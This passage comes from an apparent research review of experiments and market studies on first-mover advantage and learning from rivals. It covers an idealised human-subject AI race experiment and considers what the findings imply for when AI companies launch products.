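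| Good hint, high cost | 35% (0%) | 68% (100%) | 23% (0%) |
| Bad hint, low cost | 11% (0%) | 45% (100%) | 11% (0%) |
| Bad hint, high cost | 7% (0%) | 22% (0%) | 6% (0%) |

Students with a good hint and a high cost were three times as likely to invest in the second round if the other student had invested in the first. But they reacted less to the other student's choice than they should have, and about a third of them didn't wait at all.

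The students also failed to notice when there was more to gain by waiting. In another version, both students knew they both had high costs, so neither could count on a better-placed partner to go first. Theory predicts that 49 percent of those with a good hint would then invest at once, compared with none when costs vary. In fact, 38 percent did so when both had high costs and 35 percent when costs varied. The 2009 paper concludes from the lack of change between versions that the students were following simple rules of thumb.

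Students often made this mistake even when it cost them more money. In pairs, given how the other students really played, investing at once with a good hint and a high cost lost only about 7 cents compared with waiting and then choosing well. Ivanov and colleagues also ran the game in groups of ten, where a student who waits learns much more. There the same mistake cost about 30 cents, and 35 percent still made it. Chamley and Gale's prediction that a bigger crowd makes each player hold back also failed. When everyone had high costs, the predicted share of good-hint students investing at once fell from 49 percent in pairs to 7 percent in groups of ten, but the actual share went from 38 to 39 percent.

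The students still waited more than was best for the group. In pairs with varying costs, those with a good hint and a high cost invested at once 35 percent of the time, about halfway between the rate predicted for selfish players and the 77 percent that would have maximized the pair's joint profit.

People came much closer to the theory in an experiment where the right choice was easier to see. *The Right Choice at the Right Time* (Sgroi, 2000 working paper; published in a journal in 2003) reports an experiment with 54 people, who played in groups of nine. Each person privately drew two balls from a container that held either mostly red or mostly white balls, and had to guess which colour was in the majority. Two balls of the same colour made that colour 80 percent likely to be the majority, while one of each gave no information. A correct guess earned £3.50 in the first minute and 25p less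 for each minute of delay. Everyone could see the guesses already made.

Sgroi calculated that a person with two matching balls would lose 20p on average by waiting a minute and gain only half a penny from the extra information. A person with one ball of each colour would lose 12.5p by waiting and gain 38.5p. People with matching balls should therefore guess at once, and everyone else should wait exactly one minute and follow the majority. Participants made 90 percent of their guesses in the predicted minute and 99 percent no more than a minute late. 98 percent of their colour choices were rational given the earlier guesses they had seen.

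Even so, some groups herded onto the wrong colour. In one game, the container held mostly red balls and three people had drawn two reds, but two of them waited when they should have guessed at once. After the first minute, the board showed two guesses of white and one of red. All four people with mixed draws followed the majority, and then so did the two who had waited, leaving eight of the nine wrong. If the two had guessed red immediately, red would have led by three to two, so their delay misled the four people whose draws favoured neither colour.

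Sgroi also ran two groups in which he announced the right answer after each game. After these groups had herded onto the wrong colour, their average delay beyond the optimum rose from 0.06 minutes to about 0.4. Groups that weren't told the answer did not slow down. Two groups are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that people who have been misled by following others may watch for longer next time, which doesn't help if the others are also waiting.

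Çelen and Hyndman (2012), in *An experiment of social learning with endogenous timing*, gave pairs of players three stages in which to choose between a fixed payoff and a gamble. A player could switch from the fixed payoff to the gamble later, but could not switch back. This resembles a launch, since a company can release a product it has held back but can't undo a release. Players delayed to see what the other did, and, as expected of people waiting to learn, they did so especially when their own information gave little support to the gamble. Risk aversion also affected their timing and often led to outcomes that were inefficient in hindsight.

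People may also respond to others' moves even when they can't learn anything from them. Jamison, Owens and Woroch, in *Social and Private Learning with Endogenous Decision Timing* (2009), gave people an old technology that paid 1 token a round and let them switch to a safe one that paid 2 or a risky one that paid either 0 or 4. Players got a new hint about the risky technology every round. The best policy was to switch in the first round, but about half of the players waited. Players decided sooner when they could see others switching, even in a version where the risky technology's value was drawn separately for each player, so others' choices carried no useful information. Making those choices informative had little further effect. A company might likewise hurry after a rival's launch even if it has learned nothing from it.

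Being free to wait may not make people better off overall. In *A comparison of endogenous and exogenous timing in a social learning experiment*, people who could choose when to decide made more accurate decisions, but the cost of waiting cancelled out the gain.

These games isolate the motive to learn by removing most of what makes a launch competitive. In those run by Ivanov and colleagues, Sgroi, and Jamison and colleagues, one player's choice never changes another's payoff, so nobody loses customers by going second. The games also include no outsiders who could be harmed. Players see only what others chose, whereas a company watching a rival's launch can also see how it turns out. A company can therefore learn more by waiting than these players could, but it also risks losing customers to the rival.

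### Racing under private risk

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

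The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who chose unsafe development in half the rounds has a 30 percent chance of losing everything. A setback harms only the winner.

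Any lead is enough to win, so a single unsafe choice beats a rival who always plays safe. In a race of the expected length, nine rounds, that choice adds only a 10 percent risk, even in the most dangerous version. But if both players choose unsafe every time, they tie and each faces the maximum risk. The table shows expected payoffs from Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas and what participants did from the second round on.

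| Maximum risk | Payoff each, if both are always safe | Payoff each, if both are always unsafe | Actual share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Before collecting data, the researchers preregistered (put on record) their hypotheses and how they would test them. They expected people to choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a person's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither hypothesis.

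The researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted. Participants made unsafe choices more often in this version than in the 60 percent version, but the comparison is weak because the researchers ran it months later with a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of participants in the 10 percent version, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version. The effect of the maximum risk is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for such differences.

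Among the other patterns Fernández Domingos and Han looked for, the clearest was that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. When a player had just chosen safe in a roughly even race, their odds of choosing unsafe in the next round were about 1.9 times as high if their opponent had just chosen unsafe. Players may have been retaliating, or they may have feared being left behind by a faster rival.

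The evidence on race position is less robust, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen safe, being a step ahead was associated with about 25% lower odds of choosing unsafe. That result is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant (*p* = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. The relationship also depends on the player's last move. In the estimates for players who had just chosen unsafe, those in front were more likely to choose unsafe again.

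Both patterns are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after their planned tests had failed. If researchers try enough predictors and combinations, some will look significant by chance, since about one in twenty tests of a nonexistent effect will pass the usual threshold. A planned test doesn't let researchers choose among results in this way. In the statistical model that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered to test risk attitudes, the opponent's last choice and race position both fall just short of significance (*p* = 0.057 and 0.064), and the effect of the opponent's choice shrinks to an odds ratio of about 1.3. That model allows each pair its own general level of risk-taking, so some of the apparent reaction to opponents may be a difference between cautious and reckless pairs.

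The patterns also don't establish cause and effect. An opponent's last move is partly a response to the player's own earlier moves, so the two can rise together without one causing the other. A computer opponent that made unsafe choices at random would give a cleaner test. Since every participant had a rival, the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin provide some evidence on this from an experiment on pay. When rewards depended on relative performance, seeing peers' strategies and results together was associated with more risk-taking, but they found no similar effect when rewards were not competitive.

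Only the winner of the race can suffer a setback, whereas a real company can suffer one from its own faulty product even if it comes second. If the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival always chooses unsafe, a player who starts safe and then copies the rival stays half a step behind and expects to earn about 17 units, more than twice the 7 from choosing unsafe throughout. Fernández Domingos and Han modelled a population in which people imitate the strategies that earn the most, and unsafe choices almost disappeared at this level of risk. Real participants still chose unsafe 56 percent of the time.

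For the question of waiting, the largest gap in these experiments is that players can't learn about hazards from a rival's progress. They know the risk formula from the start, so they can feel pressured by an opponent's unsafe choice but can't learn from it whether the technology is dangerous. They also can't hold back and watch the rival's product reach the public.

### An experiment that combines waiting and racing

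An experiment could study both the motive to race and the motive to wait by having pairs of players act as the two firms in Choi and colleagues' model. In that model, the firm that launches first wins a larger share of the market but also shows its rival whether the product is faulty.

For some randomly chosen pairs, the experimenters would hide the result of the rival's launch until the end. If people waited more when they expected to see the result, the difference would measure how much they wait in order to learn. Other participants would play alone, to show how much competition hurries people. The experiment would also test the predictions of the worked example above. In cases where the example predicts that either both players rush or both wait, the experiment would show whether people trust each other enough to wait.

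In some games, a faulty launch should also take money from a third participant who had no say in the decision. Purely selfish players would ignore this loss, so any extra caution would measure concern for the people harmed. The researchers would preregister all these comparisons, including how players respond to a rival's risky move.

None of these experiments tested companies. The participants were mostly students or people recruited online, deciding alone for a few pounds or tens of dollars. Sgroi argues that large firms, with far more at stake, are even more likely to learn from their peers, though he calls this a subjective point. Firms can pay analysts to do the calculations that students skipped, but their managers' careers may depend on being first. Teams of product managers from technology companies would make better participants, though they would still be playing for small sums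 and without shareholders watching.

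## Market studies of early and late entrants

Marketing researchers have studied whether companies that enter a market early do better than those that follow. In the 1980s, most of their evidence favoured pioneers. Later researchers looked for pioneers that had disappeared, and found that the advantage shrank or vanished depending on how they measured it.

### The case for pioneers

Much of the early evidence came from PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategies), a database of questionnaires in which individual businesses reported their market share and classed themselves as pioneers, early followers or late entrants. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, combined the published results and calculated that PIMS pioneers had an average market share of 29 percent. In one of those studies, William Robinson and Claes Fornell (1985) found that, among 371 consumer goods businesses, pioneers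 had an average share of 29 percent, early followers 17 percent and late entrants 12 percent.

In 1986, Glen Urban and colleagues found a similar pattern in a separate database of consumer brands. They estimated that the second brand to enter a market would win a share about 71 percent as large as the pioneer's, and the third about 58 percent as large. In a market with only three brands, the shares would be roughly 44, 31 and 25 percent.

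Pioneers had larger shares even among money market funds, which were very easy to copy. In a 1998 study that Lieberman and Montgomery cite, first movers held 29 percent of the market on average, second movers 19 percent and third movers 6 percent.

The trade paper *Advertising Age* published a much-quoted comparison in 1983 showing that 19 of 25 brands that had led their markets in 1923 still did. *First to Market, First to Fail*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that belief in pioneering grew so strong that some authors advised firms to announce products in advance to claim the pioneer's advantages.

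### Missing pioneers and mistaken ones

Golder and Tellis found three faults in this evidence. The most serious is survivor bias, which arose because both databases covered only businesses that still existed. Suppose ten firms each pioneer a market, five fail, and the other five each hold 20 percent of their market. A survey of the surviving firms would put the pioneers' average share at 20 percent, but the average for all ten is 10 percent.

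The databases also relied on firms to classify themselves. Usually one employee answered for the whole business, sometimes about events decades earlier. A dominant firm can easily believe that it was first, especially if the real pioneer left the market long ago. In the PIMS data, 52 percent of businesses called themselves pioneers, including direct competitors in the same product category.

The PIMS questionnaire defined a pioneer as "one of the pioneers in first developing such products or services". A firm that watched the first entrant struggle and then entered with a better product could truthfully describe itself that way. Some of the advantage that researchers credited to pioneers may therefore have belonged to quick followers, which had a chance to learn from someone else's launch.

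### What the historical record showed

To avoid these faults, Golder and Tellis studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories using 450 articles and 125 books. They preferred accounts by neutral observers written close to the time, because later accounts can overlook early entrants. In the 1960s, for example, the magazine *Financial World* described Howard Johnson's as a "pioneer in restaurant franchising" and the most fabulous success among restaurant chains, but someone asked today to name that pioneer would probably say McDonald's.

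Golder and Tellis defined the market pioneer as the first firm to sell in a new category, and counted it as a failure if it stopped selling there under its original brand name. In 14 of their 50 categories, such as soap and flour, the trade was too old for anyone to identify the first seller, so the main figures come from the other 36. They also looked at "early leaders", the firms with the largest share when each market first grew quickly.

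| | Market pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still or again leading the market when studied | 11% | 53% |

On average, early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneer. In categories that began after the Second World War, the average gap was five years. In disposable nappies, for example, Chux was on sale by 1950 and Pampers, the eventual leader, arrived in 1961. In personal computers, a small company, MITS, started selling in 1975, six years before IBM. In the postwar categories, a pioneer typically led its market for only five years, often while sales were still small.

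Pioneers of durable goods, such as video recorders, failed 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for pioneers of non-durable goods, such as detergent. Golder and Tellis attribute the difference to faster technological change in durable goods.

Only four of the 36 pioneers still led their markets: Crisco in vegetable shortening, Coca-Cola in cola, RCA in colour television and Bell in telephones. Golder and Tellis consider Crisco the only clear case of a pioneer that led because it was first. They note that early Coca-Cola contained caffeine and cocaine, which probably contributed as much to repeat sales as being first did.

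The choice of categories cannot easily explain these results. Golder and Tellis took 12 of the 36 categories from *Advertising Age*'s list of long-lasting leaders and chose another seven because they had famous pioneers. They also left out categories that never caught on, where pioneers presumably did worse.

### Objections to the historical study

The results depend on how researchers define a market. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a late entrant in copying machines because 3M and others sold copiers before it. Lieberman and Montgomery disagree and regard Xerox as the pioneer of plain-paper copying. Golder and Tellis reply that if researchers may define markets that narrowly, every leader becomes the pioneer of its own niche and nobody can test the theory.

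A more serious problem with the figures for early leaders is that these firms are identified in hindsight. A firm counts as an early leader only after it has overtaken its competitors, so it unsurprisingly tends to keep doing well, whereas a pioneer is defined by its date of entry, regardless of how it does afterwards. A company deciding when to launch can choose to enter later, but it can't choose to become an early leader. It may succeed as Pampers did, or be forgotten like many other followers.

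Pioneers should therefore be compared with all later entrants, including those that failed. With about ten brands per category in the study, the average brand held at most about 10 percent of its market. Pioneers averaged 10 percent, so by this rough measure they did about as well as a typical entrant. The survey evidence exaggerated the benefit of going first, but this study is weak evidence that going first is harmful.

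#### Who survives

In 2002, William Robinson and Sungwook Min compared the survival rates of market pioneers and early followers. They used an annual buying guide to American manufacturers to identify 167 firms that were first into new markets for industrial goods and 267 that entered next. After five years, 87 percent of the pioneers and 70 percent of the early followers had survived. After ten years, the figures were 66 and 48 percent.

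Part of this lead came from the time pioneers spent without competition. When Robinson and Min counted the ten years from the year the first follower arrived, the gap fell from 18 percentage points to 7. The smaller gap could be due to chance, but they still found a significant advantage after adjusting for differences between firms and industries.

Robinson and Min's data also have a survivor problem. They found new markets by comparing editions of the guide that were ten or more years apart, so they missed any market that appeared and quickly died, along with its pioneer. The guide's markets are also very narrow, with separate entries for aircraft lights, airport lights and aisle lights. The first maker of a new kind of light faces much less uncertainty than the first maker of a computer.

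*Order of market entry and survival risk*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, separated incremental innovations from really new products. The 184 pioneers in incremental markets survived significantly better than the 298 early followers, but in really new markets, 55 pioneers did no better than 101 early followers.

Robinson and Min found that an early follower's chance of survival rose as it waited, peaked when it entered about two years after the pioneer, and then fell. They suggest that a short wait clears up important doubts about customers and technology, while a longer one adds little knowledge and gives the pioneer time to grow stronger. They caution that the best delay is probably shorter in faster-moving markets, and that another follower may enter first while a company waits.

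### Share, profit and the choice of method

Market share was the easiest outcome to measure, but a firm can hold a large share and earn little. William Boulding and Markus Christen's *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage* (2003) used the PIMS data to study profit. It found that pioneers had the usual advantage with customers, but their higher costs outweighed it, so in the long run they were less profitable than later entrants. Pioneers did earn more for the first 12 to 14 years.

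Because of that delay, a company may still gain overall by going first. Suppose pioneering raises profit by $1 million a year for 13 years and then reduces it by the same amount every year after that. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the early gains are worth about $7.1 million today and the later losses about $2.9 million. The company should go first, even though its followers will eventually be more profitable. Boulding and Christen also found that pioneers could keep their profit advantage if they had patent protection and a strong market position, and if buyers learned little over time.

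Results for foreign companies entering China also depended on the measure. Lieberman and Montgomery describe a study of 96 such companies in which earlier entrants had higher returns on sales and equity. But during their first three years of operation, early entrants earned only a little over half the return on investment of late entrants.

Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon's 1997 *Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage* pooled the results of earlier statistical tests to examine how much such choices affect the conclusions. Tests that used market share were much more likely to find an advantage than tests that used profit or survival. Tests were also more likely to find one if researchers had selected individual industries to study or had not measured the entrants' competitive strength. The results suggest that tests that avoided all these practices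 would find an advantage no more often than chance.

VanderWerf and Mahon, however, found little sign that leaving out failed firms changes a test's conclusion. This seems to conflict with Golder and Tellis, who found that pioneers averaged 19 percent of the market when only survivors were counted and 10 percent when all were. But both findings can be right, because leaving out failures inflates the average share of pioneers and followers alike. If followers fail as often as pioneers, or more often, as Robinson and Min found, leaving out failures may hardly change the gap between the two groups, or may even narrow it. Survivor bias is then a better reason to distrust the 29 percent figure than to dismiss the difference between 29 and 17 percent.

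Differences in the entrants' strength are harder to correct for. A company with better engineers may be able to launch sooner and also sell more, in which case its success is not due to its launch date. In Robinson and Fornell's consumer goods data, the benefit of pioneering disappeared once they controlled for product quality, price, advertising and the number of competitors. But if a firm has a better product because it started earlier, controlling for quality hides part of the advantage of pioneering.

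Ideally, researchers would compare how a pioneer performed with how the same firm would have performed had it entered later. Kubilay Cirik and Richard Makadok proposed in 2023 that researchers try to estimate this difference, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Occasionally the order of entry is random, as it was in each local area when Washington State licensed cannabis shops by lottery. *Three Essays on Entry Timing*, another Purdue dissertation, uses that lottery to separate the effect of going first from the kind of firm that goes first.

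### How late entrants overtake

Average results show little about how a late entrant succeeds. In *Late Mover Advantage* (1998), Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi examined 13 prescription drug brands in two categories, using American sales records from the 1970s and 1980s. Each category had a pioneer, one late entrant that doctors rated as more innovative, and several others that they rated as no better than the pioneer.

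The two innovative drugs entered about six and three years after the pioneers in their categories, and both overtook them. In the last month of data, doctors in one category wrote 1.72 million prescriptions for the innovative drug and 0.99 million for the pioneer. In the other category, they wrote 1.54 million and 0.83 million. The imitators averaged less than 0.3 million in each.

To find out why, Shankar and colleagues split each brand's sales into first trials and repeat prescriptions. The innovative drugs had the highest repeat rates and the imitators the lowest. As an innovative drug spread, it slowed the pioneer's growth and made the pioneer's marketing less effective. The pioneer's sales had no measurable effect on the innovative drug, and the imitators had no measurable effect on the pioneer.

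A follower's improvements had to make up for its delay. By the researchers' estimate, a drug that doctors considered 2 percent more innovative than the pioneer could enter up to 38 months later and still reach the same potential market. A drug they considered 15 percent more innovative could wait 118 months. These estimates come from a regression on only 13 brands, so they are more useful for illustrating the trade-off than for measuring it.

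The study also can't show how often innovation succeeds, because Shankar and colleagues analysed two markets in which an innovative latecomer had already overtaken the pioneer. Both innovators entered well before any of the imitators, so the study can't fully separate the effect of innovation from that of timing. The results are still discouraging for a company that waits and then launches a copy.

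### The pace of technical change

Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla argued in 2005 that a pioneer's prospects depend on how fast two things change, the market and the technology. Lieberman and Montgomery set out the four combinations, with an example of each:

| | Market changes slowly | Market changes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology changes slowly** | Adhesive tape: a lead can last | Sewing machines: a lead can last if the firm can produce and distribute enough |
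| **Technology changes fast** | Digital cameras: a lead is unlikely even at first | Personal computers: a short-lived lead at best |

When technology changes slowly, a pioneer mainly has to worry about imitation, which patents, customer habits or control of distribution can help prevent. These defences work less well when a rival can offer something better. Digital Equipment Corporation pioneered the minicomputer, which was smaller and cheaper than a mainframe, but collapsed when personal computers replaced minicomputers.

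Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas (2016), in *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages*, tested part of this argument on European mobile phone operators. The first operators to launch second-generation (2G) networks, which mainly carried calls and text messages, led their competitors in market share and profit. UCLA Anderson Review reports that they lost both advantages when faster third-generation (3G) networks arrived.

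Cass Business School's *Get in first for a lead that lasts* describes an earlier study by the same researchers, covering 65 mobile operators in 19 European markets from 1998 to 2007. In most countries, first movers were consistently more successful than later entrants. The two studies' findings are compatible if a lead tends to last within one generation of technology but not into the next. Mobile operators also need government licences to use the airwaves, which limits how many rivals can enter and probably made the early leads last longer than they would in an open market.

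The leader in one generation of technology sometimes keeps its lead in the next. Samsung became the first company to sell each new generation of a common type of memory chip, charged high prices while it had few competitors, and used the profits to be first again. Franco and colleagues (2009) found that pioneering a new generation of disk drives benefited only firms with strong technology. Such firms benefit from being early, but their expertise is what allows them to be early repeatedly.

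### Late entry is not the same as learning

None of these studies shows that followers won because they learned from the pioneer. Golder and Tellis think that early leaders succeeded because they spotted an opportunity and committed large resources to it. IBM could have outsold MITS in personal computers through its sales force and reputation alone. The makers of the innovative drugs may have started their research before the pioneers launched, in which case they brought better chemistry to market but learned little from the pioneers' customers. Robinson and Min's two-year peak is closer to what learning would produce, but a firm could also use two years to raise money or build a factory. Separating these explanations requires data on what followers could see and how they responded. Studies of learning from rivals' results and failures provide such data.

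Entry dates also don't show which firms chose to wait. A firm that entered 13 years after the pioneer probably had nothing to sell in the first year, and may not have existed then. The studies group such firms with any that had a product ready and held it back. A company with a finished AI system does have a product ready, so the average results of late entrants are a poor guide to what it would gain by waiting six months.

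### What carries over to AI

These numbers mostly don't apply to AI, because they describe detergents, drugs and machine parts, in markets where followers often had years to respond. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 46 major innovations in which the average time before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for innovations from 1967 to 1986. AI companies release new models several times a year, so a follower that waited the two years in Robinson and Min's study would face products several generations better than the one it was watching. The best delay may now be months, but none of these studies estimates it.

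A technological lead is short-lived when the technology itself changes fast, and this is the finding most likely to apply to AI. A rival's next model can end an AI product's lead, as 3G ended the lead of the 2G pioneers. Being first with any single model is therefore worth less, and a company loses less by waiting. The ability to build the best model repeatedly, as Samsung did with memory chips, is still as valuable, so a laboratory that delays a launch still has to continue its research.

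Late entrants that merely imitate probably do poorly in AI too, so a follower needs to come out of its wait with a product that is better or cheaper. How much better it must be depends on how easily customers switch. The doctors in Shankar and colleagues' study rarely moved a patient from a drug that was working, which protected whichever brand they had prescribed first. Someone comparing two chatbots can ask both the same question within a minute, so a better latecomer should win that person over more easily. Like the doctors, a company has more reason to stay with an AI agent that has already learned its files and routines.

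The product's novelty probably matters too. In the Purdue dissertation, pioneers of really new products survived no better than their early followers, while pioneers in incremental markets did have an edge. An AI product of a new kind, launched with no clear idea of who will use it, resembles the really new products, and an improved version of a familiar product is closer to the incremental ones. So waiting for a rival likely makes most sense when nobody yet knows what the product is for, though the dissertation's industrial goods are only distantly comparable to AI.

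A large early market share is also weak evidence that an AI company was right to launch first. VanderWerf and Mahon's results show that early entrants often appear to have an advantage when success is measured by market share, but not when it is measured by profit or survival. The pioneers that Boulding and Christen studied lost their lead because of high costs. AI services are expensive to run, so a company can gain millions of users and lose money on many of them.

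Market studies are almost no help on safety because they measure market share, profit and survival, but not harm to customers or anyone else. In Golder and Tellis's figures, a brand that disappeared because it injured people would count the same as one that ran out of money, and a dangerous product that sold well would count as a success.

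## Studies of learning from rivals' results and failures

To show that a firm learned from a rival, a researcher has to know what the rival revealed and when, and whether the firm changed course soon afterwards. Product launches seldom leave a record of this, but drug trials, oil wells and medical device approvals often do, because companies have to report them to governments or investors.

### How firms react to a rival's failed trial

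Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, followed 10,639 drug projects between 1997 and 2014, each aimed at developing one drug for one disease. All had reached phase II, usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. Krieger measured how often companies dropped a project in the two quarters after a rival's drug failed, and compared this with how often they dropped projects for the same disease that had spent as long in phase II without news of a rival's failure.

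When a rival's drug fails, a company has one fewer competitor, but if the two companies' drugs work the same way, its own drug is also more likely to fail. Krieger separated these effects by sorting failed drugs by the disease they were meant to treat and by their mechanism, meaning which molecule in the body they act on and how.

| What the failed drug had in common with the company's drug | Change in the rate at which companies dropped their project |
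|---|---|
| Same disease, same mechanism | 109% higher |
| Different disease, same mechanism | 17% higher |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No significant change |

In the last case, companies were more likely to carry on after the rival's exit if they had few other competitors.

Some companies have said they were reacting to a rival. In spring 2018, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a drug with the same target, citing that failure. Bristol-Myers also closed three trials of its own drug against that target, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

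The 109 percent increase is from a low base, since companies dropped only about 1.2 percent of projects in an average quarter. At double that rate, roughly 5 percent of companies quit in the half-year after the most relevant kind of failure. Krieger estimates that learning from competitors redirected more than $2 billion of research spending, but can't say whether the companies that quit made the right decision.

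Similar drugs could also fail at about the same time because of their own results, without companies learning from each other. Krieger therefore looked separately at projects that had only recently entered phase II. The median phase II trial lasts more than two years, so these companies probably had no results of their own yet, but they reacted about as strongly. Companies also didn't start dropping projects before the rival's announcement, as they might have if the same bad news had been reaching everyone.

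Krieger's results are good evidence that firms use information from rivals, but they don't show that firms gain by waiting for it. Drug companies rarely wait on purpose, since their patents are running out and trials take years. Companies that were ahead of the failed rival also reacted at least as strongly as those behind it.

Companies may even enter a field because rivals are already there. Projects with more than five competitors using the same mechanism were about 24 percent more likely to end at any point in phase II. Krieger interprets this to mean that companies start riskier projects when they expect rivals' results to warn them early if the idea is bad, which would make quitting cheaper.

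### Waiting for a neighbour to drill

Oil companies have more reason to wait. They sell into a world market, so a company that lets its neighbour drill first doesn't lose customers to it. *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* (Hodgson, 2024) studies drilling in the North Sea from 1964 to 1990. The British government licensed the seabed in blocks of about 22 by 18 kilometres. Oil deposits cluster, so a company can learn about its own block from a well on the next one. Hodgson estimates a correlation of 0.47 between the chances of success at locations one block apart, but a company learns almost nothing from a well three blocks away.

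A company could keep an exploration well's results confidential for about five years, but news could leak through contractors, shared employees or visible activity at the site. Hodgson estimates that companies learned a rival's result 64 percent of the time, which was frequent enough to make waiting attractive.

Hodgson then simulated what would have happened if companies had ignored the benefit of waiting to see each other's results. They drilled about a year and a half earlier, and the industry's total gain from exploration rose by 52 percent. A second simulation kept the incentive to wait but let every company see every result. The gain rose by 24 percent, because companies drilled fewer wells in places that others already knew were poor.

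This makes it hard to decide how long to let companies keep results secret. Secrecy reduces free-riding but also makes companies repeat each other's mistakes. In Hodgson's simulations, immediate publication worked best and raised the industry's gain by 28 percent. But a confidentiality period of seven and a half years also did better than the actual five years, so a modest change in either direction could help. Grouping each company's licences together added 4 percent, since each company then learned more about its own blocks from its wells, and its rivals learned less from them.

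These percentages come from a model fitted to drilling records, and nobody has observed a North Sea without free-riding. Companies can also delay drilling for other reasons, such as a low oil price. The same doubt applies to a well-known 1996 study by Kenneth Hendricks and Robert Porter. As Hodgson reports, they found that drilling in the Gulf of Mexico rose sharply when leases were about to expire. Companies would do this if they were waiting for their neighbours to drill first, but a company with no neighbours would also do it if it was hoping for a better price.

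Still, the North Sea gives the best evidence here that too few firms enter, as Choi and colleagues' model predicts. In the model, each firm waits for another to run the experiment, so all of them earn less.

### Early access and better evidence

Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, tested how much doctors learned from ordinary use of coronary stents, tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries. Between 2004 and 2013, the European Union required makers to show that a stent was safe, while the United States also required them to show that it was effective, which often meant a large randomised trial.

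On average, European doctors could choose from 39 stents, compared with 11 in the United States, and they got the stents that reached both markets 10 months earlier. But they often knew less about the stents they were using. Makers had published a clinical trial for 20 percent of the stents sold only in Europe, compared with 85 percent of those with American approval. Trials of the American-approved stents were also larger, with an average of 1,313 patients instead of 280.

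Many stents were on sale in Europe while their makers were still testing them for American approval. Grennan and Town compared European hospitals' use of these stents with their use of stents that were not in American trials. As the trials went on, use of the stents being tested increased and became steadier, as it would if doctors were learning how good each one was. Neither change happened for the other stents, although doctors were using them too. Grennan and Town conclude that European doctors learned from the American trials and practically nothing from everyday use, because nobody was systematically recording the outcomes of each stent.

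Makers chose better stents to take to America. That could explain why those stents became more popular, but it doesn't easily explain why their use became steadier. Use of the two groups of stents varied by similar amounts at first, which suggests that doctors had been about equally unsure of both.

Europe therefore got stents first and learned from the testing that American rules required. Grennan and Town estimate that European welfare from stents would have been 6.4 percent lower if American rules had been as light as Europe's. They also estimate that Europe could have gained 3 to 7 percent by requiring trials at least 16 to 17 months longer itself. The American rules were statistically indistinguishable from the best policy in their model. If doctors could have learned as much from stents already on sale as from trials, at no extra cost, the gain would have been 15 to 18 percent.

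Both regions required evidence of safety, so the study can't show what happens when a product goes on sale without it. The more useful finding for a follower is that a product can be in wide use for years while people learn very little from it. Gans's argument that some harms surface only through use is therefore incomplete, because someone also has to record the results.

### Learning what the regulator wants

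A pioneer can also make approval easier for the firms that follow it. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied American medical device approvals from 1977 to 2007 and found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of device spent 34 percent longer in the process than the next. The difference was 7.2 months, which implies that approval took about 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for the follower. Stern roughly estimates that a delay of this length costs at least 7 percent of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market.

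Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, which suggests that pioneers don't wait longer simply because their technology is newer and harder to judge. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives the example of implantable defibrillators. From 1998, some modified versions received a new product code, and their approvals were slow even though the regulator had years of experience with such devices.

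Much of the delay seems to come from uncertainty about what evidence the regulator will accept. After the regulator published guidance, approval times fell by about 6.6 months for drug-eluting stents, 5.5 for other stents, 4.9 for catheter ablation devices and 2.8 for heart valves. Regulators may publish guidance only once they are comfortable with a type of device, so some of this drop might have happened anyway.

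A company with a finished device still has little reason to delay applying just to get a faster approval. Suppose it waits until the pioneer wins approval after 28 months, then applies and wins its own 21 months later. It saves seven months in the approval process but reaches the market 21 months later than if it had applied at the start. The saving mainly benefits companies that were going to be late anyway. It may not exist in other industries, since earlier studies of drugs found that regulators favoured early movers.

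### Failed rocket launches

In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied whether organisations that launch rockets learn more from success or from failure. Companies can't easily hide a rocket failure, so their rivals can learn from it too. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again. After a year, they also retained 89 percent of what they had learned from failures, but only 34 percent of what they had learned from successes.

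These results mainly concern an organisation's own failures, so they provide little evidence of what it learns from a rival's. The organisation that lost the rocket has the design files, the staff and a strong reason to find the fault, while a competitor may have only news reports.

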